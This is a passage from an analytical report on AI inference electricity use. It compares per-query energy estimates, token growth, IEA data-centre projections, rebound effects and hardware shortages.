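This figure is probably too low. The formula assumes that speed stays at its peak for very long answers, but speed falls in the benchmarks behind it. Llama 3.1 405B generated 4,572 tokens a second with 2,048-token answers and 2,911 with 4,096-token answers. Chung and colleagues likewise found that long reasoning used twice as much energy per token as ordinary conversation.

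Long prompts also increase the energy per query. With 5,000-token prompts and 500-token answers, the benchmark speed of Llama 3.1 405B dropped to 579 tokens a second, which implies about 2 Wh per query. The main estimate assumes 500-token prompts, so it is a poor guide to coding agents that send tens of thousands of tokens with each call, although prompt caching would avoid much of the work of processing those tokens. Mytton thinks energy per query is becoming "a weak unit of analysis" for this reason and prefers energy per completed task.

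### The projected 8- to 20-fold reduction

Oviedo and colleagues also estimated how far energy per query could still fall with techniques that some operators already use or will soon be able to use. They took a range of gains for each layer from published results and reran the calculation for one layer at a time.

| Layer | Assumed gain | Median query, down from 0.31 Wh | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
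| Models | 1.5 to 10 times | 0.08 Wh | Distillation, shorter numbers, cheaper attention |
| Serving | 1.5 to 5 times | 0.11 Wh | Separate machines for prefill and decode, sending easy questions to small models |
| Hardware and data centres | 1.5 to 2.5 times | 0.16 Wh | Blackwell chips, better cooling |

The evidence is strongest for hardware. The B200's 35% energy saving in laboratory tests is an efficiency gain of about 1.5 times, at the bottom of the range. Reaching 2.5 times would also require better cooling and power management, or faster response speeds, where Blackwell's lead is larger.

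Researchers have demonstrated the individual serving techniques, and one system that adjusts itself to response-time targets cut energy use by more than half. Many of the other results Oviedo and colleagues cite are gains in speed or cost rather than energy, and some are smaller on a full server, which is the starting point here. For example, they cite a two- to threefold speedup from speculative decoding, which uses extra energy in large batches.

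The gains from model improvements are the largest and the least certain, because they count only if the answers stay as good. The starting figure of 0.31 Wh may also already include part of them. One listed gain is that Nemotron models generate 1.9 to 4 times as many tokens per second as DeepSeek-R1, but Nemotron Ultra is one of the three models on which the starting figure is based.

The total of 8 to 20 times comes from multiplying values chosen from these ranges: 1.5 × 2 × 2.5 = 7.5 at the low end and 2 × 2.5 × 4 = 20 at the high end. Nobody has measured a service that made all three changes from this starting point. Oviedo and colleagues cite Google's 33-fold fall as a precedent, but Google started from a far higher figure, and part of its fall may reflect a change in which model served the median prompt.

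### From 3 watt-hours to 0.3

The best-known older estimate, about 3 Wh per ChatGPT query, comes from de Vries's *The growing energy footprint of artificial intelligence* (2023), a commentary in *Joule*. It relied on *The Inference Cost Of Search Disruption* (2023), a SemiAnalysis article in which Patel and Ahmad calculated that OpenAI needed 3,617 servers, each with eight A100s, to answer 195 million requests a day. De Vries calculated that these servers would use 564 megawatt-hours a day at their maximum power of 6.5 kilowatts each, and divided that by the number of requests to get "at most" 2.9 Wh per request.

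De Vries offered two cross-checks on the 2.9 Wh estimate, but neither adds much. The first took a remark by Alphabet's chairman that a chatbot exchange might cost ten times as much as a search, and multiplied Google's 2009 figure of 0.3 Wh per search by ten, although the remark was about money. The second was a range of 6.9 to 8.9 Wh per search for adding a chatbot to every Google search. The top of that range uses the same server model as the 2.9 Wh estimate. It is three times higher because Patel and Ahmad sized the servers for 320,000 searches a second, about 28 billion a day, while de Vries divided the servers' daily electricity use by 9 billion searches.

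In early 2025, Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* estimated that a typical query uses about 0.3 Wh. It assumed that GPT-4o has 100 billion active parameters and writes 500 tokens, which takes 100 trillion operations. An H100 can do 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so at 10% of that speed one chip takes about a second to write the answer. Including its share of the server and data centre, each chip draws up to 1,500 watts. Epoch AI assumed 70% of that, which over one second comes to about 1,050 joules, or 0.3 Wh.

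Comparing the two sets of inputs shows where the tenfold drop came from.

| Input | De Vries | Epoch AI | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 2,000 tokens | 500 tokens | 4 times lower |
| Active parameters | 175 billion | 100 billion | 1.75 times lower |
| Chip, by peak speed per watt of server power | A100 | H100 | 2 times lower |
| Power drawn | 100% of maximum | 70% | 1.4 times lower |
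| Data-centre overhead | Left out | Included | 1.2 times higher |
| Share of peak speed used | About 17% | 10% | 1.75 times higher |

Better hardware accounts for a factor of two. The smaller model accounts for another factor of 1.75, if both guesses about its size are right. The remaining factor of about 2.8 comes from changed assumptions, mainly about the length of the answer. With Epoch AI's assumptions about answer length, power, overhead and utilisation, de Vries's calculation would have given about 1 Wh for early 2023.

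On equal assumptions, the estimates fall by a factor of about 3.5 in two years, or 1.9 a year, rather than tenfold. Patel and Ahmad assumed unusually long answers of 2,000 tokens, while the later estimate assumed 500. ChatGPT's answers did not shrink by that much over the two years. The tenfold fall works out to a factor of 3.2 a year, which is close to the threefold yearly gain that Gundlach and colleagues found in prices only by coincidence. Even the corrected figure depends on a peak chip speed and two guessed parameter counts.

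Epoch AI's utilisation figure is also uncertain. Epoch AI inferred the 10% from the prices companies charge to run Llama 3.1 405B, assuming no profit. In the benchmarks used by Oviedo and colleagues, that model reached roughly 10 to 20% of the chips' 8-bit peak, which supports the guess, but DeepSeek-R1 reached less than 1%. For a 300-token answer from DeepSeek-R1, Epoch AI's method would give about 0.07 Wh, while Oviedo and colleagues estimate 0.63 Wh. GPT-4o is probably a mixture-of-experts model like DeepSeek-R1, so an estimate based on its arithmetic could be wrong by a similar amount.

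Estimates can also rise for reasons unrelated to efficiency. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a guide that Epoch AI updated in July, estimates that a 100-word message to a free chatbot uses about 0.6 Wh. That is double the 2025 figure, but it includes a share of the energy used to develop the model. Both estimates put the computation for an answer at around 100 trillion operations.

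### Matching closed models to open ones

The newest estimates for closed models come from CLEER (Closed-model Latent Energy Estimation Range), which the Sustainable AI Group launched on 29 September 2026. Sasha Luccioni, formerly of Hugging Face, and Boris Gamazaychikov, former head of AI sustainability at Salesforce, lead the firm, according to BetaKit's *Ex-Hugging Face, Salesforce leaders partner on AI sustainability venture*.

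CLEER estimates the energy use of closed models without guessing their parameter counts. According to Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard*, the group first measured open models on known hardware, in more than 2,400 test runs covering 425 million tokens. It then matches each closed model to the open models with the most similar observed performance, and estimates its energy per token from the measured power curves. The estimate includes accelerators, host servers, idle capacity and overhead.

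Each model gets the same number of tokens, taken from logs of real chats and coding-agent sessions, so the comparison doesn't account for differences in how much models tend to write.

The matching is the weakest step. Two models can look alike from outside even if one runs on TPUs or shares its chips among many more users. The default PUE is 1.45, an average for US data centres, and users can change it. For a model that runs in Google's own data centres, where the PUE is 1.09, the default would raise the estimate by a third. Such errors matter less when comparing models than when adding up electricity use, and Heatmap News' *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026) presented the results as relative energy intensity.

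### Low occupancy

Benchmarks usually run on full servers, and most estimates based on them assume the same. Uptime Institute's *The problem with energy per token* (2026) warns that the same cluster can produce very different amounts of output depending on how its operator configures and uses it. The institute's companion page, *Interactive AI token energy and carbon tool* (2026), adds that companies running their own models often have uneven demand and long idle periods, so the same hardware can use far more energy per token than it does in benchmarks.

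To account for quiet hours, Oviedo and colleagues assume that an H100 server draws 2.7 kilowatts when idle and 11.3 at full load, and that power rises linearly with load in between.

| Average load | Energy per token, relative to a full server |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 |
| 75% (their assumption) | 1.08 |
| 30% | 1.6 |
| 10% | 3.2 |
| 5% | 5.5 |

At a 30% load, idle power raises energy per token by about as much as moving from the H100 to the B200 lowers it. At 10%, it would cancel a threefold improvement in serving software. The real increase can be larger, because a lightly loaded server also runs smaller batches. *Position* gives 0.3 to 0.7 as the usual range for a related measure of utilisation.

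### Joules per token from different studies

*Position*, published in May 2026, also compiles estimates of energy per token for models with about 65 billion parameters on an H100.

| Design | Requests in the batch | Energy per token | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention, 16-bit numbers | 8 | 3.5 J | Measured |
| Ordinary attention, 4-bit numbers | 8 | 1.2 J | Measured |
| Attention with a compressed key-value cache | 24 | 1.1 J | Measured |
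| Compressed cache and 4-bit numbers | 24 | 0.35 J | Projected |

The paper calls the table illustrative because the rows come from separate studies with different software, workloads and measurement boundaries. The third row also has three times as many requests per batch as the first, so its lower figure cannot be attributed to the compressed cache alone.

The threefold energy saving from 4-bit numbers at a batch size of 8 is surprising, because shorter numbers increased energy use at that batch size in tests by Chung and colleagues. Those tests used different models and a different number format, so both results may be right, but neither can be generalized to all models.

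The first row's 3.5 joules per token is high for a busy service. In the benchmarks that Oviedo and colleagues used, Llama 3.1 70B, a slightly larger model, generated 14,630 tokens a second on a full eight-GPU server with 8-bit numbers. That is about 0.49 joules per token for the whole server at 70% power, a seventh of the first row's figure. Most of the gap probably comes from the first row's small batch and longer number format.

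The last row is roughly the first row multiplied by the two measured savings, which assumes that neither reduces the other.

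## Electricity statistics and the growth of usage

Energy per query has fallen, but AI's total electricity use also depends on how many people use it, how often, and for what. For inference, the total is the product of four numbers:

Total energy = users × tasks per user × tokens per task × energy per token

Suppose that in one year a service gains 50% more users, each user gives it 20% more tasks, each task takes four times as many tokens, and energy per token falls to a third. Total electricity use is then 1.5 × 1.2 × 4 ÷ 3 = 2.4 times as high, even though each token takes 67% less energy.

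The formula works only with means, so it can't use a median such as Google's 0.24 Wh per Gemini prompt. The energy per token must also include the energy used to read prompts, and the total excludes training.

### Published usage figures

No large AI company appears to publish all four numbers. Spencer and Singh note that there are no comprehensive statistics on how often and how intensively people use AI. They report that the major providers' active users tripled and their revenue grew fivefold over the year before April 2026. They also cite 2.5 billion ChatGPT prompts a day in mid-2025, which is the product of the first two numbers for that service.

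Google publishes something close to the first three terms multiplied together. At its developer conference in May 2026, it said it was processing 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, about seven times as many as a year earlier, according to ETtoday's *Google I/O 2026正式開場 Gemini月活破9億、Docs Live今夏登場* (2026). Its quarterly results also give the number of tokens that customers send through its API, which lets outside software call its models. The figures below come from Google (2025), Google's *Q1 2026 earnings call* (2026), Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) and Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026).

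| Results for | API tokens per minute | Monthly users of the Gemini app |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 7 billion | about 650 million |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 10 billion | |
| First quarter of 2026 | over 16 billion | |
| Second quarter of 2026 | about 22 billion | 950 million |
| Third quarter of 2026 | nearly 32 billion | over 1 billion |

API traffic grew about 4.6-fold in a year, while the number of app users grew by a little over half. The two can grow at different rates because a company's program can send millions of requests without anyone typing a prompt. In May 2026 the API carried between a fifth and a third of Google's tokens. The rest came from Google's own products, such as the app and search.

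Token counts are a poor guide to electricity use. The tokens a company processes probably include those the model reads as well as those it writes, and reading a token takes far less energy. If each of Google's 3.2 quadrillion monthly tokens took the hypothetical server's 0.55 joules, the company would need about 6 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billions of kilowatt-hours) a year. Its text traffic probably needs less. For comparison, Spencer and Singh estimate that Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together used 110 TWh in 2024 for everything they do.

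The IEA also tracks OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models. Slides from June 2026 by Natalie Kauf of the IEA chart OpenRouter's traffic from April 2025 to April 2026, on an axis that extends to eight times the 2025 level. OpenRouter does not cover people who use ChatGPT or Gemini directly, so its growth may differ a lot from that of AI use as a whole.

### Data-centre electricity

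Data centres' electricity use is better documented than AI usage, though it is still an estimate. According to the IEA's April 2026 press release *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, data centres used about 485 TWh in 2025, up 17% from about 415 TWh in 2024, while total electricity demand grew 3%. Use by AI-focused data centres, which have many servers with accelerators, rose 50%.

The IEA projects that all data centres will use about 950 TWh in 2030, roughly 3% of the world's electricity. Spencer and Singh project about 465 TWh for AI-focused centres that year, slightly more than three times their 2025 level. The earlier levels in the table's second row follow from those growth rates.

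| Electricity use, TWh | 2024 | 2025 | 2030, projected |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data centres | 415 | 485 | 950 |
| AI-focused | about 100 | about 150 | 465 |
| All others | about 315 | about 335 | 485 |

AI-focused data centres therefore accounted for about 50 of the 70 TWh added in 2025, while electricity use at other data centres grew by about 6%. The projection assumes that electricity use at AI-focused centres will grow about 25% a year until 2030, half the 2025 rate.

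The 50% rise does not measure inference, because AI-focused centres also train models and ordinary data centres run some AI. Spencer and Singh write that most AI energy use has shifted from training to inference, but they don't give the shares.

### The claim of a tenfold fall each year

The IEA also states that energy use per AI task has been "dropping by at least an order of magnitude annually in recent years". If that were right, a task that took 1 Wh in 2023 would take at most 0.001 Wh in 2026.

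The report gives four kinds of evidence for the efficiency gains. The computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold efficiency gain each year. The performance per watt of leading chips rose 30–40% a year. Token prices fell by orders of magnitude over several years. Google measured a 33-fold fall in the energy used by its median Gemini prompt.

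Only Google's figure shows a fall of more than tenfold in the energy used per task. Even if the whole efficiency gain in training computation carried over to inference, that gain and the gain from chips would together give less than a fourfold improvement a year. To reach tenfold, better serving software would have to add a factor of about 2.6 every year, but its largest gains, such as continuous batching, come from changes an operator makes only once. Prices also reflect profit margins, and electricity is a small part of the price.

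Google's figure covers only one year, so it can't establish a rate for "recent years". The median prompt took 7.91 Wh in May 2024. If energy per prompt had also fallen tenfold over the previous year, the median prompt in May 2023 would have taken 79 Wh, enough to run a ten-kilowatt server for 28 seconds on that prompt alone. 79 Wh is about 27 times the upper estimate that de Vries published for a ChatGPT request in 2023. Part of the 33-fold fall may also come from a change in which model served the median prompt.

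The claim is more plausible for a simple task held at a fixed quality, such as answering a factual question as well as a 2023 model did. A much smaller model can often do that now, and the price of reaching a given score on some tests has fallen by more than tenfold a year. But few users keep to the old quality, and the IEA did not limit its claim to such cases.

### Why output did not necessarily grow 15-fold

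The growth in AI-focused centres' electricity use can't be combined with the fall in electricity per task to calculate how many more tasks they did, because the two rates describe different things. For example, combining a 50% rise in electricity use in 2025 with a fall to a tenth as much electricity per task would wrongly give 1.5 × 10 = 15 times as many tasks.

The totals include electricity for training, so the estimate is wrong if inference's share changed. If inference took half of the 100 TWh in 2024 and 60% of the 150 TWh in 2025, its electricity use would have risen from 50 to 90 TWh, or 1.8-fold, which would imply 18 times as many tasks instead of 15. The actual shares are unknown, so correcting for training could raise or lower the estimate.

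The mix of tasks matters more. According to Spencer and Singh, a high-resolution image can take ten times as much energy as a short text answer, and a video hundreds to thousands of times as much. If video and agents that hardly existed the year before used half of the 90 TWh in 2025, the older kinds of task used 45 TWh, slightly less than in 2024. With a tenfold gain in efficiency, the number of these older tasks would have risen only ninefold.

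As a rough check, if Google's traffic was typical of the industry and electricity for inference rose 50% in a year, energy per processed token fell by a factor of 3 (based on 4.6-fold growth in its API tokens) to 4.7 (based on sevenfold growth in all its tokens). The periods don't match, since the IEA's figure is for 2025 and Google's run into 2026. The share of tokens that models only read has probably grown as agents send longer prompts, so energy per token written would have fallen less.

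### More tokens for each task

Tokens per task have been rising, mainly because models now write out long reasoning before they answer. In the tests by Chung and colleagues, Qwen 3 32B used 95 joules for a chat answer and 2,192 for a reasoning answer, which had 11 times as many tokens and used twice as much energy per token. At that ratio, a service that moved a tenth of its chats to reasoning mode would triple its electricity use.

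Hugging Face's AI Energy Score, a public benchmark of open models, gives a much larger ratio. Its second version tests models with reasoning on and off, one request at a time. Spencer and Singh used its results to compare types of use and counted only the GPUs' electricity.

| Use | Energy per query |
|---|---|
| Text answer, medium-sized model | 0.05 Wh |
| Text answer, large mixture of experts | 0.31 Wh |
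| Medium-sized model with reasoning, or as an agent | 1.14 to 7.6 Wh |
| Medium-sized model as an agent with reasoning | 50 Wh |

The medium-sized model is a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama that DeepSeek trained on its own model's reasoning. Spencer and Singh estimated the agent figures by scaling up the model's measured energy to a job of four to six calls. They say the estimates indicate only the order of magnitude.

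The thousandfold gap between the first and last rows depends heavily on how short the plain answer was. When a request runs alone, an H100 uses about 13 joules per token to read 70 billion 16-bit parameters, based on the coefficient in *From Tokens to Watt-hours*. At that rate, 0.05 Wh (180 joules) is enough for only about 14 tokens, roughly one short sentence. An ordinary 500-token chat answer would take nearly 2 Wh, so an agent with reasoning would use about 27 times as much under the same conditions.

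Testing one request at a time also inflates all these figures. Processing requests in batches cut energy per answer 11- to 20-fold in tests by Saad-Falcon and colleagues. In a busy data centre, the 50 Wh job might therefore use about 3 to 5 Wh on the chips.

Coding agents can use more because they reread so much text. Suppose an agent makes 40 calls, each with a 27,000-token prompt (the average in Artificial Analysis' agent benchmark), and writes 500 tokens per call. It reads 1.08 million tokens and writes 20,000. Suppose also that the model has 100 billion active parameters and performs two operations per parameter for each token, at 0.52 pJ per operation.

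| Step | Without prompt caching | With 90% of the prompt cached |
|---|---|---|
| Reading prompts | 31 Wh | 3 Wh |
| Writing, at 0.55 J per token | 3 Wh | 3 Wh |
| Total | 34 Wh | 6 Wh |

A 500-token chat answer on the hypothetical server takes 0.08 Wh, so the 40-call coding job uses about 80 times as much with caching and 450 times as much without. The figures for reading input include only the arithmetic, so the real totals would be higher. Many coding jobs take more calls.

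People want a limited amount of chat text, but agents can run without anyone waiting for them, so their use of tokens has no natural limit. Kauf writes that the electricity data centres use today could generate more text than all the world's adults could read in a year. At 0.55 joules per token, 485 TWh would produce about 1.4 million tokens a day for each of some 6 billion adults. A person reading 250 words a minute for 16 hours a day would get through about 320,000 tokens.

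A calculation by Spencer and Singh also shows that chat needs only a small share of AI's electricity. Ten billion text queries a day, about as many as all the world's internet searches, would use 3.6 TWh a year even at a high estimate of 1 Wh each. That is about a fortieth of what AI-focused data centres used in 2025. The rest must go to training, images and video, agents and business uses that companies do not report. Spencer and Singh complain that no company that publishes its energy per query has said how it will divide its planned capacity among these uses.

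### The rebound effect

Economists measure the rebound effect as the share of an expected saving that extra use cancels. Suppose a service uses 100 gigawatt-hours a year and engineers halve its energy per token, which should save 50 gigawatt-hours. If people respond by using 40% more tokens, the service uses 70 gigawatt-hours and the rebound is 40%. If they use 2.5 times as many tokens, it uses 125 and the rebound is 150%. A rebound above 100% is called the Jevons paradox, after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's coal consumption.

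Only the extra use that the saving causes counts as rebound. Some of the growth would have happened anyway, because models gained new abilities or more people heard about them. Spencer and Singh describe the growing adoption of AI as the Jevons paradox, but they attribute it to both lower costs and more capable tools, and don't measure either.

How much an energy saving lowers prices depends on how engineers achieve it. Electricity was only about 2% of the price OpenRouter listed for Qwen 3 32B, so if energy per token halved and nothing else changed, a provider could cut the price by about 1%. Lowering a chip's power limit saves only electricity, and it makes the chip slightly slower. Larger batches and better software produce more tokens from each chip in an hour, so they cut the cost of the chip per token as well as the electricity. Most of the big energy savings also increase output per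 chip, so they can lower prices a lot.

Economists use elasticity to describe how strongly usage responds to price. If the elasticity is constant, usage grows by the factor by which the price fell, raised to the power of the elasticity. If a saving halves both the energy and the price per token, total electricity use stays the same when the elasticity is 1 and rises when it is higher.

Google's 4.6-fold growth in API tokens can be used to estimate roughly how elastic demand would have to be for price alone to explain recent growth. The estimate depends on which price series reflects the prices customers faced.

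| Yearly fall in price | Source of the price series | Elasticity needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | Mid-range models, Du | 3.2 |
| 1.9-fold | Economy models, Du | 2.4 |
| 3-fold | Fixed test score, Gundlach and colleagues | 1.4 |

An elasticity of 2.4 or 3.2 would mean that customers were unusually sensitive to price, so by Du's figures something besides price probably drove much of the growth. If prices are measured at a fixed quality instead, cheaper tokens could explain all of it. None of these series tracks Google's own prices, so the comparison can't show how much of the growth came from lower prices.

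There is more direct evidence that new abilities matter. Providers' revenue grew fivefold while their users tripled, so revenue per user rose to about 1.7 times its earlier level even as prices fell. Gundlach and colleagues found that running the best available model on a test cost 3 to 18 times more each year, and many customers paid for it. People who only wanted the old service at a lower price would have had little reason to pay more. Lower prices alone can also raise revenue if the elasticity is above 1, but that would not explain why customers move to more expensive models.

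Lower prices and new abilities also increase usage together. Developers will use an agent that reads a million tokens to fix a bug only if it can do the job and the tokens are cheap enough. If the price rose from 45 cents per million tokens to $45, few developers would use the agent for small bugs. Comparing the use of one unchanged model before and after a price cut would give a cleaner estimate of the response to price, but it would miss the new products that cheap tokens make possible.

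### When chips and power are scarce

Whatever the elasticity, efficiency saves little electricity while operators can't get enough chips and power. At 0.55 joules per token, a data centre with a 100-megawatt grid connection and more customers than it can serve produces 182 million tokens a second. If its engineers halve the energy per token, it produces 364 million tokens a second and still draws 100 megawatts.

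It would make no commercial sense for the operator to switch off half the servers, even though the rest could serve the same customers. Spencer and Singh put the cost of an advanced AI data centre, including its computers, at $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt of capacity, or about $9,000 a year spread over five years. Running that kilowatt all year uses 8,760 kWh, which costs about $900 at 10 cents per kWh, so switching it off would save only about a tenth of what the capacity costs each year.

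The main shortages were these as of April 2026:

| What is scarce | Wait |
|---|---|
| Grid connections | 5 to 10 years in many places |
| Gas turbines | about 5 years |
| Transformers | 2 to 3 years |
| New memory-chip factories | about 2 years |

Memory was the tightest limit on chip supply. Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, and manufacturers' stocks fell from almost four months' supply to about three weeks'. Analysts cited by Spencer and Singh think there is enough high-bandwidth memory for at most about 25 gigawatts of new AI servers a year through 2027.

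Google reported in its second-quarter results for 2026 that its cloud business had $514 billion of signed but undelivered orders, up from just over $460 billion the quarter before. Some of these contracts run for years, so the figure doesn't measure unmet demand today, but it suggests that Google could sell additional capacity quickly.

The effect of an efficiency gain depends on whether a site is short of power or chips. If chips are waiting for power, lowering the power each chip draws lets the operator plug in more of them. If the site has power but too few chips, software that gets more tokens from each chip increases output and barely changes electricity use. At a site short of chips, only a measure that lowers a chip's power without raising its output, such as a power cap, would save electricity, and the operator has little reason to slow the chips down.

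An efficiency gain can reduce electricity use compared with producing the same tokens on less efficient machines. But those machines could not have produced that many tokens, because nobody could have built enough power supply to run them. Savings will appear in electricity statistics once operators have spare capacity and respond by ordering fewer servers.

### The 2010s

Efficiency gains have nearly offset growth in computing before. Eric Masanet and colleagues estimated in *Science* in 2020 that the world's data centres did about 6.5 times as much work in 2018 as in 2010, while their electricity use rose only about 6%, to 205 TWh. These figures imply that energy per unit of work fell about 20% a year.

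Companies achieved much of this by moving work from small, half-empty server rooms to large cloud data centres. One machine could then do the work of several that had mostly been idle, and the larger buildings needed less electricity for cooling. Faster processors and more efficient storage drives also helped.

Efficiency gains in the 2010s had to offset growth that was modest by current standards. Data-centre work rose about 26% a year in that decade, while Google's token count rose about sevenfold in the year to May 2026. Much of the saving also came from eliminating waste that no longer exists at the largest operators. Google's energy overhead, for example, is now only 9%. *Energy demand from AI*, a chapter of the IEA's 2025 report, shows that data-centre electricity use was already growing 12% a year between 2019 and 2024.

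Consolidating idle servers also let companies do the same work with fewer machines, at a time when they could buy as many as they liked, whereas operators of AI data centres now use each saving to serve more requests on machines they already run around the clock.

### How the IEA makes its forecast

The IEA bases its forecast on shipments of servers, especially accelerators, rather than on the number of queries and the energy each one takes. It does so because these machines use most of the electricity and manufacturers plan their production several years ahead. Spencer and Singh use projections from the research firm Omdia, which expects accelerator shipments to be 2.2 times as high in 2030 as in 2025.

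To estimate electricity use from server shipments, a forecaster adds new servers to those already running, subtracts retired ones, and multiplies the total by average power per server, hours of operation and overhead, measured as power usage effectiveness (PUE). In the IEA's central projection, the Base Case, the industry adds about 20 gigawatts of accelerated servers a year by 2030. If one year's additions drew half their rated power on average, at a PUE of 1.2, they would use about 105 TWh a year.

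A software update that doubles tokens per joule changes the forecast only if buyers then order fewer chips. The forecast thus assumes that demand will fill every chip shipped, so it can't be used as evidence that a rebound will happen. If the energy efficiency of leading chips keeps improving by 30–40% a year and the whole stock keeps pace, a tripling of electricity use would mean 11 to 16 times as much computing in AI-focused data centres by 2030. Kauf infers from the level of investment and the projected electricity use that new kinds of use, such as agents, must grow very fast. If customers don't want that much computing, companies will cancel orders or leave servers idle.

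Forecasting from shipments has an advantage over counting queries. Nobody knows how many tasks people will give to AI in 2030, but factories can only make so many chips by then. The method is weaker further ahead, because companies can build new factories and power plants. The IEA therefore models several cases, and its 2025 report gives these results for 2035:

| Case | Main assumption | Electricity use in 2035 |
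|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off | Faster adoption, fewer shortages | over 1,700 TWh |
| Base | Current trends and shortages | about 1,200 TWh |
| High Efficiency | Same demand as Base, faster efficiency gains | about 970 TWh |
| Headwinds | Slower adoption, local delays | about 700 TWh |

The Base figure follows from the statement that Lift-Off is about 45% higher. According to the IEA, electricity use levels off in the Headwinds Case because efficiency gains offset most of the growth in usage, much as they did in the early 2010s.

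In the High Efficiency Case, data centres use over 15% less electricity than in the Base Case. The case assumes that operators choose models no larger than each task needs, that models, chips and buildings improve faster, and that some work may move to phones, computers and other devices outside data centres. Those devices also use electricity, so part of the saving would only shift electricity use elsewhere.

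The case also keeps demand for AI the same as in the Base Case, although cheaper tokens would probably raise it (a rebound effect), so about 15% is closer to an upper limit on what those measures would save. Choosing smaller models also goes against current practice. Spencer and Singh observe that competition and users' expectations push companies to deploy more capable models than a task requires. In April 2026 they left the case largely unchanged but made it diverge from the Base Case somewhat later, partly because energy-intensive uses such as agents were spreading.
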